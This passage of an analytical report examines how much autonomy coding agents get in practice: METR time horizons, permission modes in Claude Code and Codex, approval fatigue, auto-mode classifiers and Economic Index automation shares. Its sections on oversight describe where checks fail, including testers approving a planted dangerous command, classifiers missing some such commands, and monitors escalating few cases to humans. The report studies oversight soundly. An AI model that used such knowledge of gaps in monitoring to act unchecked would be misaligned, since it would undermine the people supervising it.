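The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two Claude models, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. People who need dependable results therefore gained much less than the 50% horizon suggests, although the intervals are too wide to measure either change precisely.

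METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. According to Metavert, METR's page showed no later update as of 6 October.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

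### Is there a "deployment overhang"?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It bases this on the smooth rise in turn duration, results among its own staff, and a comparison with METR's time horizon.

One of Anthropic's explanations for the smooth rise in turn duration is that Claude Code kept improving. A better product can let the same model manage longer jobs, in which case the agent's abilities were growing along with users' demands. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that users were making fuller use of abilities the models already had. Turn duration also doesn't measure whether the work was any good, and longer turns would be evidence of spare capacity only if the additional work succeeded.

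Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But new models, including Claude Opus 4.5, came out during those months. Better models could explain both changes, even if people were already giving earlier models as much autonomy as they could handle.

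The most striking comparison seems to be with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration was about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's is human working time and turn duration is the agent's running time. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures, but concludes in the main text that together they suggest practice lags behind what models can handle.

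The gap can disappear when both numbers are expressed in hours of human work. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about five hours of human work, which matches the horizon. At the speed in the database example, where the agent did eight hours of work in 40 minutes, the same turn covers more than eight hours. If the agent spends most of the turn waiting for tests, the turn covers much less and some gap remains. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people and doesn't publish exact running times, so the size and direction of the gap are unknown.

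The 50% success rate is also a generous standard for what a model can handle, since few people would leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for Opus 4.5 falls to 49 minutes of human work, which an agent working seven times as fast would finish in seven minutes. By that standard, the longest turns in Claude Code went beyond what the model could do reliably.

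METR's tasks are also easier than real work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Most turns are far shorter than any of these limits, but that doesn't prove there is an overhang either. A turn may be short because the job is small, such as renaming a file, or because Claude stopped to ask a question when the user would have been happy to let it continue. Short turns would be evidence of an overhang only if people were breaking up jobs that the agent could have finished alone.

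In the Economic Index, Anthropic rated only 49% of API tasks and 67% of chat conversations as successful, which suggests that many people already work close to the models' limits. If they were being very cautious, nearly everything they delegated should succeed. The API figure is probably too low, because a single exchange can come from the middle of a job that later succeeded. Both figures also predate Opus 4.5, and people may now be delegating less than newer models can handle.

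Comparing people who use the same model gives better evidence for an overhang. OpenAI's employees ran far more agents at once than its customers did, and for many more hours in total. This suggests that some customers could delegate more than they do, although the employees' work may suit agents better. A direct test would take users with the same model and similar tasks, randomly assign some of them to let their agents run longer before checking on them, and compare how much of the work succeeded in each group.

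## How often people let agents act without approving each step

Coding agents let users choose how closely to supervise a run. During a 40-minute run, a programmer might approve a dozen commands or leave the agent unattended. The loosest setting, full auto-approve, lets the agent take every action without a person's approval.

### From approving everything to approving nothing

A coding agent asks for permission with a prompt, which pauses the program until the user accepts or rejects the proposed action. The settings determine which actions trigger a prompt and who answers it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code's settings, lists six modes, and the table applies four of them to the invoice bug. Of that job's ten actions, four searched or read files, two edited or added files, and four were commands that ran tests, ran a script or saved the change.

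| Mode | Who decides | Actions a person approves | Actions a classifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person, except when the agent only reads | 6 | 0 |
| Accept edits | A person, except for reading and editing files | 4 | 0 |
| Auto | A classifier, except for reading and editing files | 0 | 4 |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, with a few exceptions such as deleting critical folders | 0 | 0 |

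Even in manual mode, a person doesn't approve every action. The share is smaller still in OpenAI's Codex, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one project and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only to go outside the sandbox, for example to reach the internet. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so a person reviewing the rest would have decided on about 7% of actions. Codex also has a Full Access setting, which removes the sandbox and the approval requests, and an Auto-review setting, in which a second agent answers the requests.

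Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a similar arrangement for its programming tool. Commands run in a sandbox and the model needs the user's approval to leave it, but users can let the model reach the network automatically.

Users can also loosen manual mode one rule at a time. Someone tired of approving test runs might permanently allow every command that begins with "python", but a Python program can also delete files or send data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. If those last two figures are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run nearly any command without asking. If they are percentages of the people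 who wrote rules, about 24% of active users did so. Either way, many people using manual mode have agents that can do almost anything without approval.

### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

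We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether people are paying attention, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. If one command in 200 deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands. OpenAI's Auto-review approves around 99% of the requests that reach it, and OpenAI considers it a useful safeguard.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people read some of what they are asked to approve, but a plan also gives them more to object to. Once a user has agreed to a plan, most of the commands that follow should be unsurprising.

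A better test is to insert a command that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

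The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at stake. People guarding their employer's database may read prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result while making the alternative to manual approval the default, so it had a reason to welcome a low number. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the alternative's security.

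The limited outside evidence also suggests that people approve out of habit. In a 16-person user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

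Some prompts also give even a careful reader too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what its code will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval to 80. Because the researchers started from cases that had gone wrong, these numbers don't measure how often uninformative prompts or automatic approval lead to trouble.

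If the testers' 13.6% held in real use, manual approval would stop about one dangerous command in seven. Switching to full auto-approve would then remove some oversight, but much less than the change of setting suggests, and agents in manual mode would be more autonomous than they look. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this last point about agents in finance, and recommends checking how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice deliberately wrong ones. Anthropic's reports on Claude Code give approval rates but not approval times, which would show how many prompts users accept too quickly to have read them.

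### What experienced users do

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

The people who trust the agent most also interrupt it most, which Anthropic explains as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because the important thing is that people are in a position to intervene.

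Anthropic concedes that other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, so interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering an option they would have preferred from the start.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. These users may have auto-approved from their first week. If users who approve every step tend to use the tool less, the auto-approval rate would rise with experience even if nobody changed their behaviour.

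The study also doesn't report whether the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average interruption rate is 9%, which matches the published figure. In that case, nobody would be monitoring the auto-approved sessions. This example is extreme, but the published averages don't rule it out. Comparing the same users' interruption rates in auto-approved and manual sessions would test this possibility.

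Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user either had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

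The rise in interruptions adds up over a session, although it is only four percentage points per turn and The Decoder describes it as small. In a typical session of four turns, assuming each turn is equally likely to be interrupted, the chance of at least one interruption rises from about 19% to 31%.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study done outside Anthropic, found a lower interruption rate than Anthropic did. In real users' sessions with coding agents, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were using it to write code. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Anthropic found instead that Claude asked more often than people interrupted. The two studies cover different users and may define a request for clarification differently.

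*SWE-chat* also found that users corrected the agent after it had finished a turn more often than they interrupted it, even when they relied on it to write all the code. Correcting the agent afterward is still supervision, but neither the auto-approve rate nor the interruption rate captures it.

Jellyfish Research tried to measure supervision more directly, as the percentage of each turn during which a person was active. By its definition, supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of that difference arises because Jellyfish counts a turn as ending when the person next types something, so the person has been mostly inactive during a very long turn. The result doesn't show whether anyone was watching the screen.

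### Why a curve by experience is not a trend over time

The share of all sessions that use full auto-approve depends partly on how many come from new users, so the rise from 20% to over 40% as users gain experience does not necessarily mean that full auto-approve will become steadily more common overall. The table uses invented mixes of new and experienced users, with new users always auto-approving 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%.

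| | Sessions by new users | Sessions by experienced users | Auto-approved sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| After rapid growth | 160 | 40 | 48 | 24% |
| After growth slows | 40 | 160 | 72 | 36% |

In this example, the share of auto-approved sessions changes even though neither newcomers nor experienced users change their behaviour. When the product grows quickly, the share falls from 30% to 24%, which could be mistaken for growing caution, while the number of such sessions rises by 60%. When growth slows and the newcomers gain experience, the share climbs to 36%. The initial fall is realistic for early 2026, when Claude Code's user base doubled in about six weeks.

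The curve may also partly reflect a time trend. Since the accounts were all new in September, nobody could have reached 750 sessions by October. The most experienced users' sessions therefore come from the later months, when Claude Code had better models, while the beginners' sessions are spread over the whole period. If everyone became more willing to auto-approve after the new models arrived, some of that change would look like an effect of experience. To separate the two, Anthropic would need to compare users with the same number of sessions in different months.

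Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell in late 2025, even though more experienced Claude Code users generally interrupt a larger share of turns. The two measures differ, but anyone predicting the staff's behaviour from the general pattern would have expected an increase.

Few figures track approvals over time. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. This can't be compared with the February figures to show a rise or a fall, because a session that starts in manual mode can still run without a prompt if the user's own rules cover every command. Anthropic does report that the share of users with a rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Rules stay in place until someone removes them, so this share tends to grow as users stay with the product. The increase shows that more people had loosened manual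 mode, but not how often their rules let commands run without approval.

### Human involvement in API traffic

Anthropic can't see which approval settings customers use when they build their own agents on its API, so it had a classifier judge from the text surrounding each action whether a person was involved in some way. The classifier found human involvement in 73% of all sampled actions. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

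These percentages are not approval rates. A person can take part in a conversation with an agent without approving the particular action under review.

These figures are also upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. For example, if an agent moderates a forum, the classifier could mistake a message's author for someone supervising the agent. If it made this kind of mistake for a fifth of the actions with no human involvement, the true overall figure would be about 66% instead of 73%. If it did so for half of those actions, the figure would be 46%.

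The 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the text Anthropic can analyse. It doesn't count any later review of the finished work.

Anthropic suggests two reasons why human involvement is lower on complex tasks. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic can't check the second explanation because it has no measure of how experienced its API customers' users are. The classifier's errors could also explain some of the gap, if simple tasks more often include people's messages as material to be processed.

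Human involvement varies with task complexity, so the overall rate could fall even if people kept supervising each kind of task the same way. If actions were split evenly between simple and complex tasks, the rates above would give an overall rate of 77%. If complex tasks grew to 80% of actions, it would drop to 71%.

Some agents are designed to run without a person present. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, lists six such products, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Their agents often start when an email arrives or a database changes, then run without human involvement. The survey also found that browser agents offer few chances to step in partway through.

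### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle way between approving every prompt and turning the prompts off. It was first available as a preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had already chosen a different default could keep their choice. More recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

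In auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project, since the user can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which checks them in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second brought that down to 0.4%.

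The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withheld these so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the program stops.

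In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier still lets some dangerous actions through, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode makes the full auto-approve rate hard to interpret. If the rate counts sessions in which no person approves an action, it combines auto mode sessions with sessions in which nothing checks the agent. Suppose that 25% of sessions run in bypass mode and 75% in manual mode. After the default changes, 10% run in bypass mode, 65% in auto mode and 25% in manual mode. The full auto-approve rate would triple, from 25% to 75%, even though the share of sessions with no check would fall from 25% to 10%.

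The rate also becomes a weaker sign of what users want. Before August, a Claude Code user normally had to act to avoid approval prompts, for example by changing a setting or writing a rule. Now many new users get auto mode without choosing it. In companies, an administrator may decide. According to Anthropic, its customer Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The experience curve from February probably no longer holds, because beginners now start with few prompts.

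Sessions in which a person approves an action are also ambiguous. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row and the user then approves an action, the session no longer counts as fully auto-approved, even though the user did not intend to supervise it. Statistics would be more informative if they separately reported how many actions a person approved, how many a classifier approved, and how many ran with no check.

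### How many people use automatic approval

Willison quotes two members of the Claude Code team as saying that within Anthropic "almost every single person uses auto mode". This is the closest thing to an adoption figure, because Anthropic has not published the share of Claude Code sessions that run in auto mode.

For Codex, too, the only figure is internal. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review accounted for more than half of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app at OpenAI, and that its share was growing. Its share of sessions may well be lower, because repeated approval prompts are most annoying in long jobs, which also use more tokens. Auto-review sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

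No public adoption figures appear to exist for the comparable settings in Cursor or GitHub's Copilot. The available numbers therefore come from the staff of two AI companies, who know the tools unusually well and whose employers built the automatic checkers.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it runs. These agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or about one for every 4.5 million decisions. If Anthropic had asked its roughly 5,000 employees to approve every decision, each would have had to review about 9,000 per working day, or one every three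 seconds.

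## Whether use is moving from assisting people to doing the task for them

Approval settings show how closely a person supervises an agent, but not how the two divide the work. Someone can hand over a whole task and still approve every command, or turn off approvals and still give new instructions every few minutes. Anthropic's Economic Index has the longest-running data on this division. Since early 2025, it has sorted conversations with Claude into five types of interaction, grouped as automation or augmentation.

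### Five types of interaction

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task that Claude completes with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reports back on the results as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
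| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

A model assigns each conversation a type, or none if nothing fits. The automation share is the percentage of conversations labeled directive or feedback loop.

Feedback loops and task iteration are the hardest categories to tell apart. In the Index's first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the vast majority of feedback loops involved coding and debugging. The user ran Claude's code, pasted in the error message and waited for a fix. The user contributes little except the error, so it makes sense to call this automation. But Anthropic also gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the user had pointed out which paragraph was too stiff and suggested a new opening, the conversation would probably count as task iteration, and so as augmentation.

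Counting feedback loops as augmentation rather than automation can reverse the result. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts them as augmentation, finds 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation in Index data, and concludes that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance their work. Feedback loops make up 32.5 points of that augmentation. Anthropic counts them as automation, and under that grouping the same data would be 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation. These percentages come from 3,364 task-level patterns, so they may differ from the shares of conversations that Anthropic reports.

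### Cases that the grouping handles badly

The automation share doesn't measure how many decisions Claude is left to make, which Anthropic rates separately on a 1-to-5 autonomy scale. Anthropic gives the example of "Translate this paragraph into French", a request that counts as automation because it is directive but leaves Claude few decisions. The database job described earlier, in which an agent did eight hours of human work after one prompt, would also count as a single directive conversation, so the automation share would give it the same weight as the translation.

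A large job could also count as augmentation even if the AI writes all the code. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon building a billing website with Claude. Claude writes the code, while the programmer looks at each page and asks for changes. The classifier could reasonably label this "task iteration", which is a form of augmentation.

Some augmentation involves no work. Asking who won last night's match, for example, is a request for information, which fits the definition of learning. Some automation is a small part of work that a person still does, as when someone writing a report asks for ten translations in ten separate conversations and writes the rest alone. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* also notes that automating simple tasks can support a larger project that a person directs.

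A better model can also move a conversation from one group to the other without any change in what the user wants. If a user asks for a letter and accepts the first draft, the conversation is directive, but the same request may become task iteration if the draft is poor and the user spends five rounds improving it.

More work by the AI doesn't always mean less work by the person. Anthropic compared work conversations matched to the best-paid and worst-paid thirds of occupations. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. A measure that puts each conversation in one of two groups can't show that the AI and the person are both doing more.

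### The series for the chat app

The table gives the whole series for Claude's consumer products. All but the last row cover Claude.ai, the chat app.

| Report | Sample | Product | Automation | Augmentation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude.ai | 43%, later restated as 41% | 57%, later restated as 56% | 27% |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai | Not above augmentation | Not below automation | Not stated in later reports |
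| September 2025 | August 2025 | Claude.ai | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai | No figure in the main text | Up slightly | No figure in the main text |
| June 2026 | Continuous, spring 2026 | Chat and Cowork | No overall figure in the main text | No overall figure in the main text | No overall figure in the main text |

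The restated figures for the first sample add up to 97% because some conversations fit none of the five types. Excluding those conversations gives about 42% and 58%, and rounding could explain the remaining difference from the original numbers. The March 2025 row follows from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which says August was the first sample in which automation exceeded augmentation.

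Automation in the chat app has fluctuated. It rose eight points between the first sample and August 2025, then fell four by November. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

Directive conversations account for the entire rise in total automation to August. Subtracting them from total automation leaves feedback loops at about 14% of conversations in the first sample, 10% in August and 13% in November. Appel and colleagues also found that the share of tasks creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% while the share involving debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, which fits the drop in feedback loops to August. If Claude's code worked the first time more often, users would have had fewer error messages to paste back, and some feedback loops would have become directive conversations. That shift would not change total automation, which includes both types. The rest of the increase in directive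 use came mainly from task iteration and learning.

Appel and colleagues suggest that users may have needed to make fewer corrections because the models had improved, or that people had become more confident about handing over whole tasks. They think it matters for workers which explanation is right. If better models are widening the range of tasks AI can do alone, people who do those tasks are more likely to lose their jobs. If people are learning to delegate, those who learn fastest may earn more.

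### How much of the movement is real?

The choice of classifier affects the measured share of automation far more than random sampling error does. With a million conversations, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 0.1 points. Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7 to classify conversations for the March report and Sonnet 4 for the August sample. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with Sonnet 3.7, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%.

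They point out that directive use still rose significantly under the older classifier. But the rerun halves the increase in automation since the first sample, from eight percentage points to four. It also casts doubt on whether automation ever overtook augmentation. About 4% of the August conversations fit neither group, and if that share was similar in the rerun, augmentation would have been around 51%.

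The evidence for the fall by November has the same weakness. Anthropic switched classifiers again, to Sonnet 4.5, and says the effects of such changes "tend to be modest". The fall was four points, equal to the difference between two classifiers on the August data. Running Sonnet 4.5 on the August conversations would show how much of the fall came from changes in users' behavior.

Anthropic says that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. The shift appeared across many occupations and came mainly from task iteration. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share was 45% in November, compared with 41% in the first sample. But the difference is small and different models classified the two samples, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

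Changes in who uses the app could also change the automation share. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries where fewer people use Claude were more likely to delegate complete tasks, even after adjusting for the kinds of task they brought. Fast growth in those countries would raise the automation share even if nobody changed their habits. Appel and colleagues also checked whether the mix of tasks explained the rise to August, and found that directive use had grown across many occupations.

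In February 2026, a change in the mix of users may instead have contributed to a small rise in augmentation. Anthropic reports that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total as more casual users signed up, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Simple questions about sports results and the weather became more common. These would normally count as learning, one of the two types of augmentation behind the rise, along with validation.

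In the February data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely to use it directively than newer users, and more likely to iterate with it. This contradicts, at least in chat, another suggestion Anthropic made in 2025, that experienced users might automate the most. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and that people who got little out of Claude have probably stopped using it.

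In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users let the agent act without approval more often. The two results are compatible, since someone who switches off approvals can still steer the agent. Experienced users may also use Claude Code for tasks they want to delegate and the chat app for work they want to talk through. They would then look more collaborative in chat while delegating more overall.

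### Automation on the API

Use through Anthropic's API looks much more automated than chat use. In August 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation. In November, automation was about 75%. Directive use, which is one type of automation, made up 64% of records, twice its share in chat.

Anthropic also reports that automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, compared with 47% in chat. These are shares of task types, so they don't show how much of the traffic was automated. Each type counts once, however often it occurs, and a type with slightly more automation than augmentation counts the same as one that is almost entirely automated.

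Part of the gap between chat and the API probably comes from the form of the data. The main sign of directive use is little back-and-forth, and each API record is a single exchange, so it contains none. Ten rounds of collaboration in another company's writing app could reach the classifier as ten separate records, several of which might look like complete, delegated tasks.

Some of the gap is surely real, because when a company connects Claude to its complaints inbox, there is no person for Claude to collaborate with. Anthropic's February 2026 sample contained more work of this kind. The share of records for workflows such as researching sales leads and monitoring financial markets had at least doubled since the earlier sample.

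Yet Anthropic also reports that API automation "decreased sharply" in the same sample, while the report's summary mentions only a slight increase in API augmentation. Both can be true if the share of records that fit neither category grew. In August, 11% of API records already fit neither, compared with about 4% of chat conversations.

The growth of Claude Code may explain the fall in measured automation. By February it made up a large share of the API sample, and it splits each job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately. In one request, the model might receive a test result and edit a file in response. The classifier would have to label how a person and Claude were working together from this fragment, although the person might have typed the last prompt an hour earlier. Measured automation could therefore have fallen because agents were doing more of the work. Anthropic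 doesn't offer this explanation, and testing it would require separate results for Claude Code and the rest of the API.

### Work moving from chat to agents

The chat series also leaves out work that people have moved out of the chat app. Anthropic says coding is moving from collaborative use in the app to more automated use through the API. Its February sample of API use included Claude Code. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 40% of chat conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. On the API, they rose from 44% in August to 46% in November.

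The size of the later shift is less clear. Anthropic says that between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of these tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% on the API. But an 18% fall from the August chat share of about 37% would leave roughly 30%, and Anthropic puts the February share at 35%.

This migration can affect the chat series by changing the mix of conversations that remain, but the effect is probably small. Suppose 60% of coding conversations and 40% of all others are automated. If coding shrinks from 40% to 34% of conversations, overall automation falls from 48% to 46.8%. That 1.2-point drop is much smaller than the four-point drop in chat automation between August and November, when coding's share of chat fell by only about three points.

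The larger problem is that chat becomes a smaller share of all use. The table uses invented numbers to show how chat can become less automated while use as a whole becomes more automated.

| | Chat sessions | Automated chat sessions | Agent sessions | Automated agent sessions | Overall automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 | 50% | 10 | 80% | 53% |
| Later | 100 | 45% | 100 | 80% | 62.5% |

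Agent sessions are no more automated than before, and chat sessions are less automated. Overall automation still rises by almost ten percentage points because agent sessions, which are more automated than chat sessions, grow from a tenth the number of chat sessions to the same number. An increase to only 22% of all sessions would have been enough to offset the fall in chat automation.

Applying this calculation to Claude would require the number of sessions in each product, which the main text of the Index reports doesn't give. OpenAI has published something closer to this calculation. Johnston and colleagues measured the share of output tokens from OpenAI's models that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

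| | Users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

In organisations outside OpenAI, Codex already produces most of the text, although fewer than a fifth of users have used it. The average Codex user in these organisations generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user generated in ChatGPT, assuming nearly all of the organisations' users used ChatGPT. Among individual users, the ratio was at least about twenty.

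Token shares overstate how many tasks have moved to agents. An agent writes commands, code and notes on its progress that a chatbot would never need to produce, much of which no person reads. If a typical Codex task used ten times as many output tokens as a typical ChatGPT task, Codex's 63.3% share of tokens in organisations would correspond to only about 15% of tasks. The true ratio isn't public.

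People also ask the two products for different things. Johnston and colleagues find that Codex users mostly ask for work, such as fixing a bug, drafting a document or analysing data. In earlier research on ChatGPT, nearly half of prompts asked for information or advice, a larger share than asked the model to do something. As Codex's share of use grows, delegated work is likely to make up more of the total. This could happen even if nobody delegates more within either product.

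Some of the tasks people give to Codex may be ones that nobody would have done before, and others may be ones they previously did alone. Neither company's data separate these cases from tasks that moved from chat to an agent, so the data don't show that people are handing over work they used to do with help.

### The June 2026 change of method

Anthropic changed its method for the June 2026 report because chat transcripts no longer captured how people use Claude. Earlier reports each used samples from seven days, but Anthropic now samples conversations continuously and releases monthly figures. It also combines results for the chat app and Cowork, its product for longer tasks, and reports API results separately.

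The timing of a short sample can distort its results, and continuous sampling fixes this. On 14 April, just before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a report based on that week would have shown an unusual amount of tax work. The earlier samples also fell in different seasons, so students' holidays could affect a comparison between August and November. Continuous data will let Anthropic compare the same month in different years once it has at least a year of data.

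Combining chat with Cowork could lead readers to mistake a change of definition for a rise in automation. Suppose 45% of chat conversations and 80% of Cowork conversations are automated, and Cowork makes up a tenth of the combined total. The combined figure would be 48.5%, compared with 45% for chat alone. That difference would be nearly as large as the fall in automation between August and November 2025. As Cowork grew, the combined figure would keep rising even if people used each product as before.

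The API series may have a similar break. Claude Code was a large part of the API sample in February, but in June Anthropic reported it separately from the API in some results. If the new API figures exclude it, they can't be compared directly with the old ones. Anthropic could link the old and new figures in both series by calculating one month's figures under both definitions, much as it reran the August 2025 data with an older classifier.

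The June report also includes a better way to track work that moves between products. For a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic sampled up to 20 of each respondent's recent sessions across chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and calculated the share that were automated. If a respondent moved a coding job from chat to Claude Code, it would still be included in the calculation. Repeating this with the same people a year later would show whether they had begun to delegate more, which cannot be determined from any of the published series.

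Among about 9,700 respondents, people with a larger share of automated sessions expected AI to be able to do more of their work within a year. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and other aspects of their work. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasm for AI leads people to delegate more, so the result doesn't show that delegating makes people optimistic. The respondents were regular Claude users who chose to answer, so the result doesn't describe workers in general either.

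The June report appears to be the latest in the series, since in mid-November the Index's Anthropic home page was still marked as last updated on 26 June. A newer Anthropic study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), covers only the company's own staff. By August, their interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked.

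## Who makes the decisions in an agent session

A person can let an agent act without approval and still make most of the important decisions. For example, a programmer might specify which billing records to move, how to lay out the new database and how to check the result, then let the agent take a hundred actions without approving any of them. Another programmer might approve every command but ask only that the agent "make the billing site better", which leaves the agent to decide what "better" means.

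### Planning and execution decisions

In a June 2026 study, Anthropic tried to measure who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. The study covered about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier reads each transcript and lists the meaningful decisions. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributes each decision to the user or Claude, so Anthropic can calculate the user's share of each type in each session.

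The invoice repair from the start of this report might come out like this:

| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the wrong dates on invoices | Planning | User |
| Leave invoices already sent as they are | Planning | User |
| Treat the job as done once a new test passes | Planning | Agent |
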